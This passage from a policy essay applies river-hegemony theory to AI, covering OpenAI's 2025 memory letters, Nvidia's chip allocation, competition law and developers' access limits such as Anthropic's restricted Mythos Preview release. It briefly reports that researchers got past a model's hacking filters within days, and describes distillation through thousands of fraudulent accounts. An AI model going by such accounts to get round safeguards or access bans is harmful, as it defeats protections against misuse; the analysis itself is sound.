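Most of what allies have done so far is resistance. A country that lobbies for an exemption, or for a place among the trusted partners, wants better treatment from the United States but still lets Washington decide who gets access. The demand for published criteria and prior consultation goes further, because if Washington agreed to be bound by them, allies would have a say in the rules without having built anything.

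National inference capacity is harder to classify. It normally runs on American chips, so the United States could still limit its growth. But the chips and weights a country already has would give it a fallback for a few years. Its government could then refuse conditions it would otherwise have to accept, even if it still bought most of its AI from American companies.

Chinese open-weight models make a country less dependent on Washington but more dependent on Beijing, at least for the next version, because China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July, the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and more than 170 start-ups and technology firms signed a letter asking the government to keep them available. If Washington pressed allies to adopt such restrictions, it would have influence over their access to both American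 models and the Chinese alternatives.

Allies have made little use of the chokepoints they hold. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest bargaining with strengths such as Dutch lithography, much as China has done with rare earths, but none of the European politicians Nolan quotes mentioned this option. They may have thought it too dangerous to threaten a country that also guarantees their defence.

Some Europeans question the race itself. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost and argues for smaller, more efficient models. She also says the fear of falling behind helps the companies that build the largest models. In Zeitoun and colleagues' scheme for rivers, this argument challenges the hegemon's ideas. Governments that accepted it would need much less of what the United States controls. But a few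 percentage points could matter a great deal to organisations defending themselves against the best hacking models.

The closest precedent for a full alternative is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that allies will duplicate a service they cannot rely on. But Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016, and its satellites stay useful for many years. A frontier model that took that long to build would be out of date well before it was finished.

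## AI developers that reserve scarce chips and memory

A company cannot ban exports, but it can try to buy up a scarce input before its rivals do. This is the closest a developer comes to resource capture, in which a state takes a river's water unilaterally. The boldest attempt so far began on 1 October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips. Some headlines wrongly said that OpenAI had secured 40% of the world's memory, but a severe shortage followed.

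### What the letters promised

OpenAI (2025) announced that the two suppliers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DRAM is the working memory in almost every computer and phone. Manufacturers make it on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across, and a wafer start is one blank disc entering the factory. Some months later, the finished disc yields hundreds of chips or more. A figure in wafer starts therefore shows how much factory space a customer would occupy, but gives little indication of how many working chips it would get.

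Samsung described 900,000 wafers as the level that OpenAI's demand might eventually reach. SK Group (2025) promised a production system that could meet demand up to that level but left actual volumes to "further discussions". According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, the letters did not oblige anyone to deliver or accept any chips. Thirteen months later, Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, still called the figure "a production target, not a binding order".

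The 40% comes from dividing OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month by 2.25 million, the forecast monthly capacity of all DRAM factories in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*). This compares a future target with 2025 capacity. New Kerala, citing a Korean business newspaper, gives 2029 as the date for reaching the full volume. If capacity kept growing at the 8.7% a year assumed in the forecast, it would be about 3.1 million wafers a month by then, and OpenAI's share would be about 29%.

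OpenAI's target was roughly 80% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined capacity. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* puts Samsung's capacity at the time at 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at about 500,000. To meet the target, the two suppliers would have had to build many new factories or drop most of their other customers.

### Why AI memory displaces ordinary memory

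High-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside an AI processor, is also DRAM and starts on the same wafers, but each wafer yields much less of it. The chips are stacked, so each has to be larger to make room for the vertical connections, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Micron, the third large memory maker, said in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory took about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers.

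Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory from 100 wafers. If it switches 30 of those wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it gets 10 units for AI companies and makes 30 fewer units of ordinary memory for laptop makers.

In 2026 AI companies also began competing for conventional memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports third-quarter figures from the research firm Counterpoint. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled in a year, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew even faster. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, do much of their work on general-purpose servers filled with DDR5, a type of conventional memory.

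### A shortage that shows up as price

According to the same figures, total DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion for the quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. The contract price of one common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

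Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Samsung's chip business made record profits while its phone and network division lost money. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: After the DC Summit, ‘RAMageddon’ Takes Center Stage*, notes that Apple raised the price of its top iPhones by $100. He argues that small gadget makers face something close to an existential crisis, since memory can now make up 40% to 60% of the cost of their parts, up from about 5%.

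Memory is an exception to Akimitsu's rule that a chokepoint threatens supply far more than price. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to rise by half between those years. If both forecasts hold, their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, will fall by about a tenth. Much of the extra money spent on memory would go on higher prices for the same chips.

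Industry sources cited in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect an even worse shortage, with supply from the leading manufacturers shrinking by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with rising total shipments, so the forecast most likely describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, such as the firms that assemble memory modules for shops. These buyers resemble small farmers at the end of an irrigation canal, who can run out of water even when the river's flow is normal.

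### How much of this OpenAI caused

The letters cannot have started the price rises, because memory was already getting more expensive before Altman went to Seoul. They also did not commit anyone to buy anything. Demand grew across the industry, and TrendForce expects the large cloud companies to almost double their capital spending in 2026. SK Group described the deal as being about high-bandwidth memory, so it explains little of the surge in DDR5 for ordinary servers.

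But a reservation can raise prices before any chips are delivered. A phone maker that reads that one customer may take 40% of world output has good reason to sign a long contract quickly, and every contract leaves less for the next buyer. Contract prices surged after the announcement. In December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, the consumer memory brand it had run for 29 years. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC makers were still buying aggressively in late 2026 because they expected supply to be tight in 2027, even though notebook sales were already weak.

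The letters probably sped up a shortage that was already developing and made it feel worse, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The four-and-a-half-fold price rise would be a very poor estimate of OpenAI's contribution. The fairest comparison would be with a year in which AI spending grew as fast but no developer announced a giant target, and no such year exists.

### OpenAI back in Seoul

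At the end of October 2026 Altman returned to South Korea, this time in a much weaker position. Samsung had just said that it had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2027. SK Hynix said that its output through 2029 was effectively accounted for, counting both firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation. Its head of sales for high-bandwidth memory told analysts that customers were asking for "more than twice the volume we can supply". (Buyers often over-order in a shortage, so real demand may be lower.)

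Altman met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more* reports that neither company announced a supply deal afterwards. None of OpenAI, Samsung and SK appears to have said how much memory has been delivered under the 2025 letters. OpenAI may well be getting a lot of Korean memory, some of it inside the Nvidia servers it rents, but it clearly had no capacity to spare. In September it had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it could not meet demand.

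The cost of the target also suggests OpenAI never came close to it. IEEE ComSoc reports an estimate that the deal would be worth about $71 billion to the Korean companies over four years. Counterpoint's figures imply world DRAM revenue was about $43 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or around $6,300 for each wafer of capacity. At that price, 900,000 wafers a month would cost about $68 billion a year, so $71 billion would buy little more than one year at the full rate. At late-2026 prices, a full year would cost roughly $300 billion, far more than OpenAI earns. This calculation is rough because it averages cheap and expensive memory, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

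A state that dams a river can keep holding back water even if its neighbours object. OpenAI had no comparable control over memory, because it had announced a claim on supply without paying for it. The letters gave it attention and perhaps a better place in the queue, but the lasting gains went to the memory makers. According to Parekh, SK Hynix's gross margin reached 83% in a recent quarter.

### Custom chips and second suppliers

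Developers have been more successful at reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Google has used its own AI processors, called TPUs, since 2015, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Both companies rent these chips to others. Other developers have signed very large agreements with Nvidia's competitors, most of them in the autumn of 2025.

| Developer | Supplier | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
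| OpenAI | Nvidia | 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia | Letter of intent, September 2025; Nvidia invested $30 billion in early 2026 instead |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts | Agreed October 2025, first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI | Term sheet, October 2025, for completion by the end of 2029 |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars | Agreed October 2025, more than a gigawatt due in 2026 |
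| Anthropic | Amazon | About 500,000 Trainium2 chips in one project | Running by October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft, using Nvidia chips | $30 billion of cloud capacity | Agreed November 2025 |

Companies quote these deals in gigawatts because a site's power draw roughly indicates how many chips it can run. OpenAI's three agreements add up to 26 gigawatts, almost fourteen times the 1.9 or so that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the Nvidia agreement was still unsigned and that Nvidia had left it out of its sales forecasts. In March 2026, The Deep Dive reports, OpenAI dropped an expansion of its large site at Abilene, Texas.

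The AMD agreement shows how much a weaker supplier will give up to break into the market. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. In the river analogy, AMD offered a share of the benefits to a customer that might help it challenge the leader.

OpenAI's own chip has got further than many such projects. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that the first version, called Jalapeño, beats Nvidia's Blackwell chips at some tasks. OpenAI plans to develop the next generation with Samsung, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* suggests that it may use TSMC as well, which would be safer than relying on one manufacturer. But Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry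 that is running out*, points out that Samsung's most advanced factories are short of capacity.

A company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's prices and queue, but it still needs a leading-edge factory and high-bandwidth memory, which the same few companies supply to everyone. This dependence helps explain OpenAI's Korean letters. Memory makers normally sell to Nvidia or AMD, which fit the memory to their processors and sell the finished part. DIGITIMES describes the letters as a way for OpenAI to buy memory directly from the makers for its own chips.

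Anthropic rents three kinds of processor from three large cloud companies, so no single supplier can easily shut it out. This creates extra work for its engineers, who have to make the same model run well on very different hardware. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, and Google competes with it. If Google ever ran short of TPUs for its own models, Anthropic might have to rely more on its other suppliers.

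### Nvidia's power to decide who waits

When chips sell out a year ahead, the seller decides who gets them first. Nvidia mostly allocates its chips among customers instead of raising prices until demand falls, which gives it a good deal of influence over the AI industry. Around 2023 it supplied large numbers of its newest chips to CoreWeave, then a small cloud company in which it had invested, while far richer firms were waiting. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison has said that he and Elon Musk took Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to dinner and begged him to take more of their money for chips.

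Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company allocates its chips fairly. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the competing chip company Groq, said in 2024 that buyers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. Ross had an interest in saying this, and it is almost impossible to prove that Nvidia delayed an order deliberately when everyone's orders are late. But the fear can keep customers from approaching rivals even if Nvidia has never punished anyone. Water scholars describe the same effect on rivers, where an upstream state rarely has to withhold water because downstream states know that it could.

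Nvidia also shares benefits. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and many smaller firms that buy or rent its chips, which looks a lot like integration. By most of the theory's measures, Nvidia is a stronger hegemon than any developer except perhaps Google. It decides when to release new chips, its software makes it hard to switch to other chips, and until a few years ago most developers had no serious alternative. In late 2025, OpenAI got its Nvidia chips through Microsoft and Oracle rather than directly, though Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that OpenAI "does want to go direct".

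The memory shortage has exposed the limits of Nvidia's position. Nvidia needs high-bandwidth memory as much as anyone, and TrendForce expects the average price to rise 121% in 2027. But Nvidia can outbid most rivals and had made about $50 billion in advance commitments to its suppliers by late 2025, so it may well suffer less than they do. This makes it a better example of successful capture than OpenAI, because its commitments are real orders that it has the cash to honour.

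### Who holds the compute

No developer controls a shared physical bottleneck the way ASML, TSMC or the memory makers do. Google comes closest. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned more than 60%.

These figures show who owns the chips, which is a poor guide to who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent many, so much of what they use is counted under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power more than a million accelerators at the consumption typical of Nvidia servers. Anthropic's agreement with Google alone was due to bring it more than a gigawatt during 2026. The two companies therefore seem to have computing capacity of the same order of magnitude, though both have been growing so fast that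 figures from the end of 2025 are already well out of date.

Google has a quarter of the world's compute, but that doesn't let it stop anyone else from buying chips, and it needs the same memory makers as its rivals. If Google cut off Anthropic, Anthropic would lose a large part of its capacity and probably spend a difficult year replacing it. Google still wouldn't control the rest of the industry.

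### What it would take to corner an input

Samsung and SK Hynix together earned about 83% of all high-bandwidth memory revenue, by Counterpoint's estimate. A developer with binding contracts for most of their output over several years could leave its rivals to compete for Micron's output. OpenAI's letters named the right two companies but lacked commitment and money, and a developer would now need far more money than in 2025.

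A developer trying to reserve scarce memory would also need willing sellers. A memory maker with twice as many requests as it can meet has no reason to depend on one customer, especially one that might run out of funds. Its best strategy is to sign moderately long contracts with many buyers and supply each with slightly less than it wants. Han's earlier *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* reports that manufacturers were still signing long-term agreements in mid-September 2026. If prices collapsed, as they have after earlier memory booms, a rich developer could buy years of supply cheaply from makers desperate for guaranteed orders.

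New factories will also make an input harder to corner, but slowly. Micron's first new plant in Idaho should start increasing production in mid-2027, and its New York site in 2030. SK Hynix expects to begin mass production at a packaging plant in Indiana in 2029. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that ordinary DRAM prices will still be rising by 0% to 5% a quarter at the end of 2027. Whoever secures supply before then will keep an advantage for about two years, which is a long time in AI.

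### What competition law could do

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of a bottleneck input to deny it to rivals. Akimitsu borrows the idea to explain why concentration upstream gives power over everyone downstream. The law has dealt with foreclosure for more than a century. Alcoa, the American aluminium monopoly, once signed contracts in which power companies promised not to sell electricity to anyone else for making aluminium. The promise was meant to keep electricity from competitors, since Alcoa could run its own smelters without it. A court decree cancelled the contracts in 1912.

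An AI developer that paid Samsung not to supply Anthropic or Google would be in much the same position. A developer that bought a huge amount of memory for its own use would be much harder to challenge. American courts generally accept an exclusive contract unless it closes off a substantial part of the market, which they have often taken to mean at least 30% to 40%. OpenAI's letters contained no binding purchase and no known promise to refuse other customers, so they would be hard to challenge even if the reported 40% had been accurate.

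Overbuying is even harder to challenge in court. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled on a complaint that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to ruin a smaller sawmill. It held that high bids break the law only if they push the buyer's costs above what it earns from its product, and if the buyer is likely to recover its losses once the rival has gone. A loss-making AI developer might already meet the first condition, but the second would be very difficult to prove in a market with several rich competitors.

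Authorities have taken more interest in Nvidia. French officials raided its offices in 2023, and American investigators were reported in 2024 to be asking whether it penalised customers who also bought from rivals. Nvidia says it wins on merit. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with that approval. American export controls forbid some of those sales, so Nvidia may be unable to satisfy both governments.

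American competition law can reach foreign manufacturers that conspire to overcharge American buyers, so Akimitsu's view that competition law barely reaches the tightest chokepoints is too pessimistic for memory. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million.

Antitrust law is much less useful against makers that hold back supply without conspiring. In 2018 American consumers sued Samsung, Hynix and Micron, alleging that the three had limited production together. The courts dismissed the case because similar behaviour is not enough to prove an agreement, and each company could have decided independently that a shortage was profitable. Memory makers could use the same defence today. An investigation would also probably outlast the shortage, so a small developer that cannot get memory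 in 2027 would do better to look for another supplier than to wait for a judgment.

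## AI developers that restrict access to their models

Developers have struggled to control the supply of chips and memory, but each controls access to the models it keeps on its own servers. Anthropic has restricted access for a coding company that a rival was about to buy and for companies with Chinese owners. For a time, it also withheld its best hacking model from nearly everyone who wanted it.

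### Windsurf and the reported OpenAI purchase

Windsurf made a programming tool that ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the capacity it sold to Windsurf, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the firm for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said those reports were the main reason: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

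Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The American Bazaar notes that competing tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have the new Claude 4 models on launch day, while Windsurf did not. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had offered to pay for full capacity, according to the newsletter *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

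Windsurf quickly found other cloud providers for the older Claude models, but not for Claude 4. It stopped offering Claude to free users and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, so a programmer could still use Claude inside Windsurf by paying Anthropic directly. The cut hurt Windsurf as a middleman much more than it hurt its users, and competing tools gained.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained access to Claude, as one would expect if Kaplan had given the real reason. Anthropic never appealed to safety and hardly needed to, since most people accept that a company need not supply its main competitor.

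### Customers with Chinese owners

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese companies were signing up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in such countries, regardless of where the organisation operates. The US government's chip rules had covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in much the same way since 2023.

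Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) mostly gives security reasons. Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. But the announcement also gives a commercial reason, that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American and allied firms.

OpenAI had blocked Chinese developers from its programming interface in 2024, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) slightly overstates the case when it calls Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's ownership test was new, however. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions. A loss that large makes the security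 reason more believable, though a company might also accept it to slow its competitors.

Chinese developers were probably the clearest winners. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the lack of American products in China had already encouraged homegrown models. According to Anthropic, several of those developers also kept using Claude under false names.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

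In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples, including a flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Criminals could use the same ability, so Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to repair their own software and open-source code before similar models became common.

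The first group given access was Anthropic, eleven partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million worth of free use. It depends on Amazon, Google and Nvidia for computing capacity. Any sensible list would have included these three because they make so much of the world's software and hardware, but Anthropic was still sharing a scarce benefit with its own upstream suppliers.

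Most other defenders had to wait. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to software companies, got no access. American banks were testing the model in April while European banks were still waiting, and The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access. CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

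On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its restricted release of Claude Mythos, many of them in power, water and health care. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join. The US government then issued its licence order, and on 1 July the European Commission said ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

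The companies in the programme seem to have gained a lot. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

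That share fell because companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The study is good evidence that defenders found more flaws and that publishing so many did not help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the companies, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch.

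Mosk estimates that after the launch, a bounty hunter who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some firms without Mythos therefore got extra attention from human experts, which nobody seems to have planned.

### How large the jump was

The case for withholding Mythos Preview depends on how dangerous it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

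Most of these tests measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

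If this is right, it weakens both the praise for Glasswing and the complaints of those left out. Mythos Preview improved most clearly in the skill attackers need, which supports keeping the model from them. Defenders most need to find flaws, and an outsider with a public model and enough money could have done much of the same work. Mythos Preview did have one practical advantage for defenders, which is that it could show a flaw was real by writing a working attack. This saves people a lot of time checking reports.

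The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The model completed the institute's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". NeuronFeed reports that nine days later he announced that OpenAI's own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would at first go only to "critical cyber defenders".

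Anthropic withheld its model, whereas OpenAI sold its model but restricted who could use it for the riskiest tasks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with ordinary filters, defenders who proved their identity met fewer refusals, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as simulated attacks. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable.

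*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) accepts that a closed model can reduce misuse but argues that it also makes the benefits narrow and hard for others to reproduce. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic also moved toward wider access in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and Glasswing's members move into one of them.

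### Safety as a reason and as a source of power

A developer that refuses a bank access to a hacking model can say that it is protecting everyone, including the bank. If the bank agrees, it complies because it thinks it should. This is the normative mechanism on Ian Lustick's list, and it takes little effort from the developer. The safety argument is therefore a source of ideational power. It works much like securitisation, except that a company rather than a state declares the danger.

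A company's reason for restricting access can be true and still give it this kind of power. Uzbekistan's warnings about an earthquake at the Rogun Dam were reasonable because the region has earthquakes, but it dropped its opposition once it wanted the dam's electricity, even though the earthquake risk had not fallen. So it helps to check whether a restriction changes with the danger or with the interests of the company that imposed it.

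Anthropic does fairly well on this check, though some doubts remain. It gave up sales, outside testers agreed that the model was unusually capable, and a competitor that had mocked the restriction soon adopted a milder one. But access also widened soon after OpenAI offered an alternative. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release such abilities to everyone. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale, with filters meant to block hacking. The release is compatible with the earlier statement, because blocking nearly all security work is easier than separating defenders from attackers. But Amazon's researchers got past the filters within days.

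Supporters of the restriction argue that the model is dangerous and that limiting access gives time to repair vulnerable software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the model a national security risk that needs urgent action and describes Glasswing as "differential access", in which defenders get a tool before attackers do. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. Repairs made before then would protect everyone who uses the software, including people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

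The critics mostly object to who decides on access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that no African organisation was in the programme and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change that, because a private American company made the decision. It adds that once such models spread, attackers will benefit before poorly funded defenders do. Tech Policy Press complains that workers and watchdog groups had no say either. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who says that outsiders cannot evaluate a model they are not allowed to use.

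Both sides have a good case. The danger was real enough to justify a delay, and a short delay probably did more good than harm, but that doesn't make Anthropic the right body to choose who gets protected first. It published only a rough criterion, that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours large countries, since an attack could shut down every hospital in a small one without reaching that number. Anthropic also did not name the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't check whether any are African. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

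### Switching to another provider

The excluded parties could respond in several ways, and changing supplier was the quickest. In May the European Commission, which still had no access to Mythos, welcomed OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Quartz (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Raconteur lists Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica among the European companies that had already used GPT-5.5.

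Companies that use GPT-5.5-Cyber instead of Mythos may have given up little. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the two models were roughly on par. Epoch AI disagrees, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models. Still, a substitute that is available now, though a few months behind, is very useful to a company that would otherwise have nothing comparable.

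Good data on how often businesses switch are hard to find, so this section relies on these cases. They suggest that switching works well when a rival wants the customer and has a model of similar quality. Windsurf could replace the older Claude models but had no exact substitute for Claude 4. A Chinese company has fewer choices, because OpenAI also denies it access. Switching therefore protects customers against one developer's decision, but not against a policy that all the leading American developers share.

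### Waiting for an open-weight model

An excluded customer can also wait for a similarly capable open-weight model. Mosk cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in mid-2026 that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

Results on ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack 41 real flaws in a web browser's software, show the gap at the time:

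| Model | Released | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41% | Public, with filters |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 38% | Public, with filters |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | Open weights |

The first three scores come from Mosk, and the last from Woodward and Rogoyski, who add that the best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar skill would have been expected between August and November 2026. But by October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to the teams it approved. Defenders without access can eventually get a model as capable as the one approved teams once had, but by then those teams have a newer one.

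The wait for new open-weight models may be getting longer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in late November 2026 that American limits on computing power could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, until 2027, and that Moonshot might take a year or more between major releases instead of about six months. These are forecasts from a small outlet, but they show that open-weight models are a less independent alternative than they appear, because the supply of new ones depends on chips that the United States restricts.

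### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by collecting its answers and training on them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of the company's terms and its ban on Chinese customers.

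In September, Anthropic widened its accusations to seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. The Alibaba figure is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the ownership ban did not keep Chinese developers away from Claude.

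All these numbers come from Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter export controls, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved. Some developers also allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as theirs. This is more telling, because a company would hardly take that risk if its own model were just as good. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds that this exposed sensitive military and government data. The panopticon effect applies here too, to users who were not supposed to have access to Claude.

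Distillation is a form of resistance, like renting Nvidia chips abroad, but a rival's model keeps what it has already learned even after Anthropic closes the rival's account. The rival still needs answers from each new version of Claude, so it tends to remain a follower.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their limits on using their outputs to train outside models, though EconoTimes notes that the new rules are not a general ban. An honest start-up will probably obey these terms, but a developer already using stolen payment cards has little reason to.

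### A right to access

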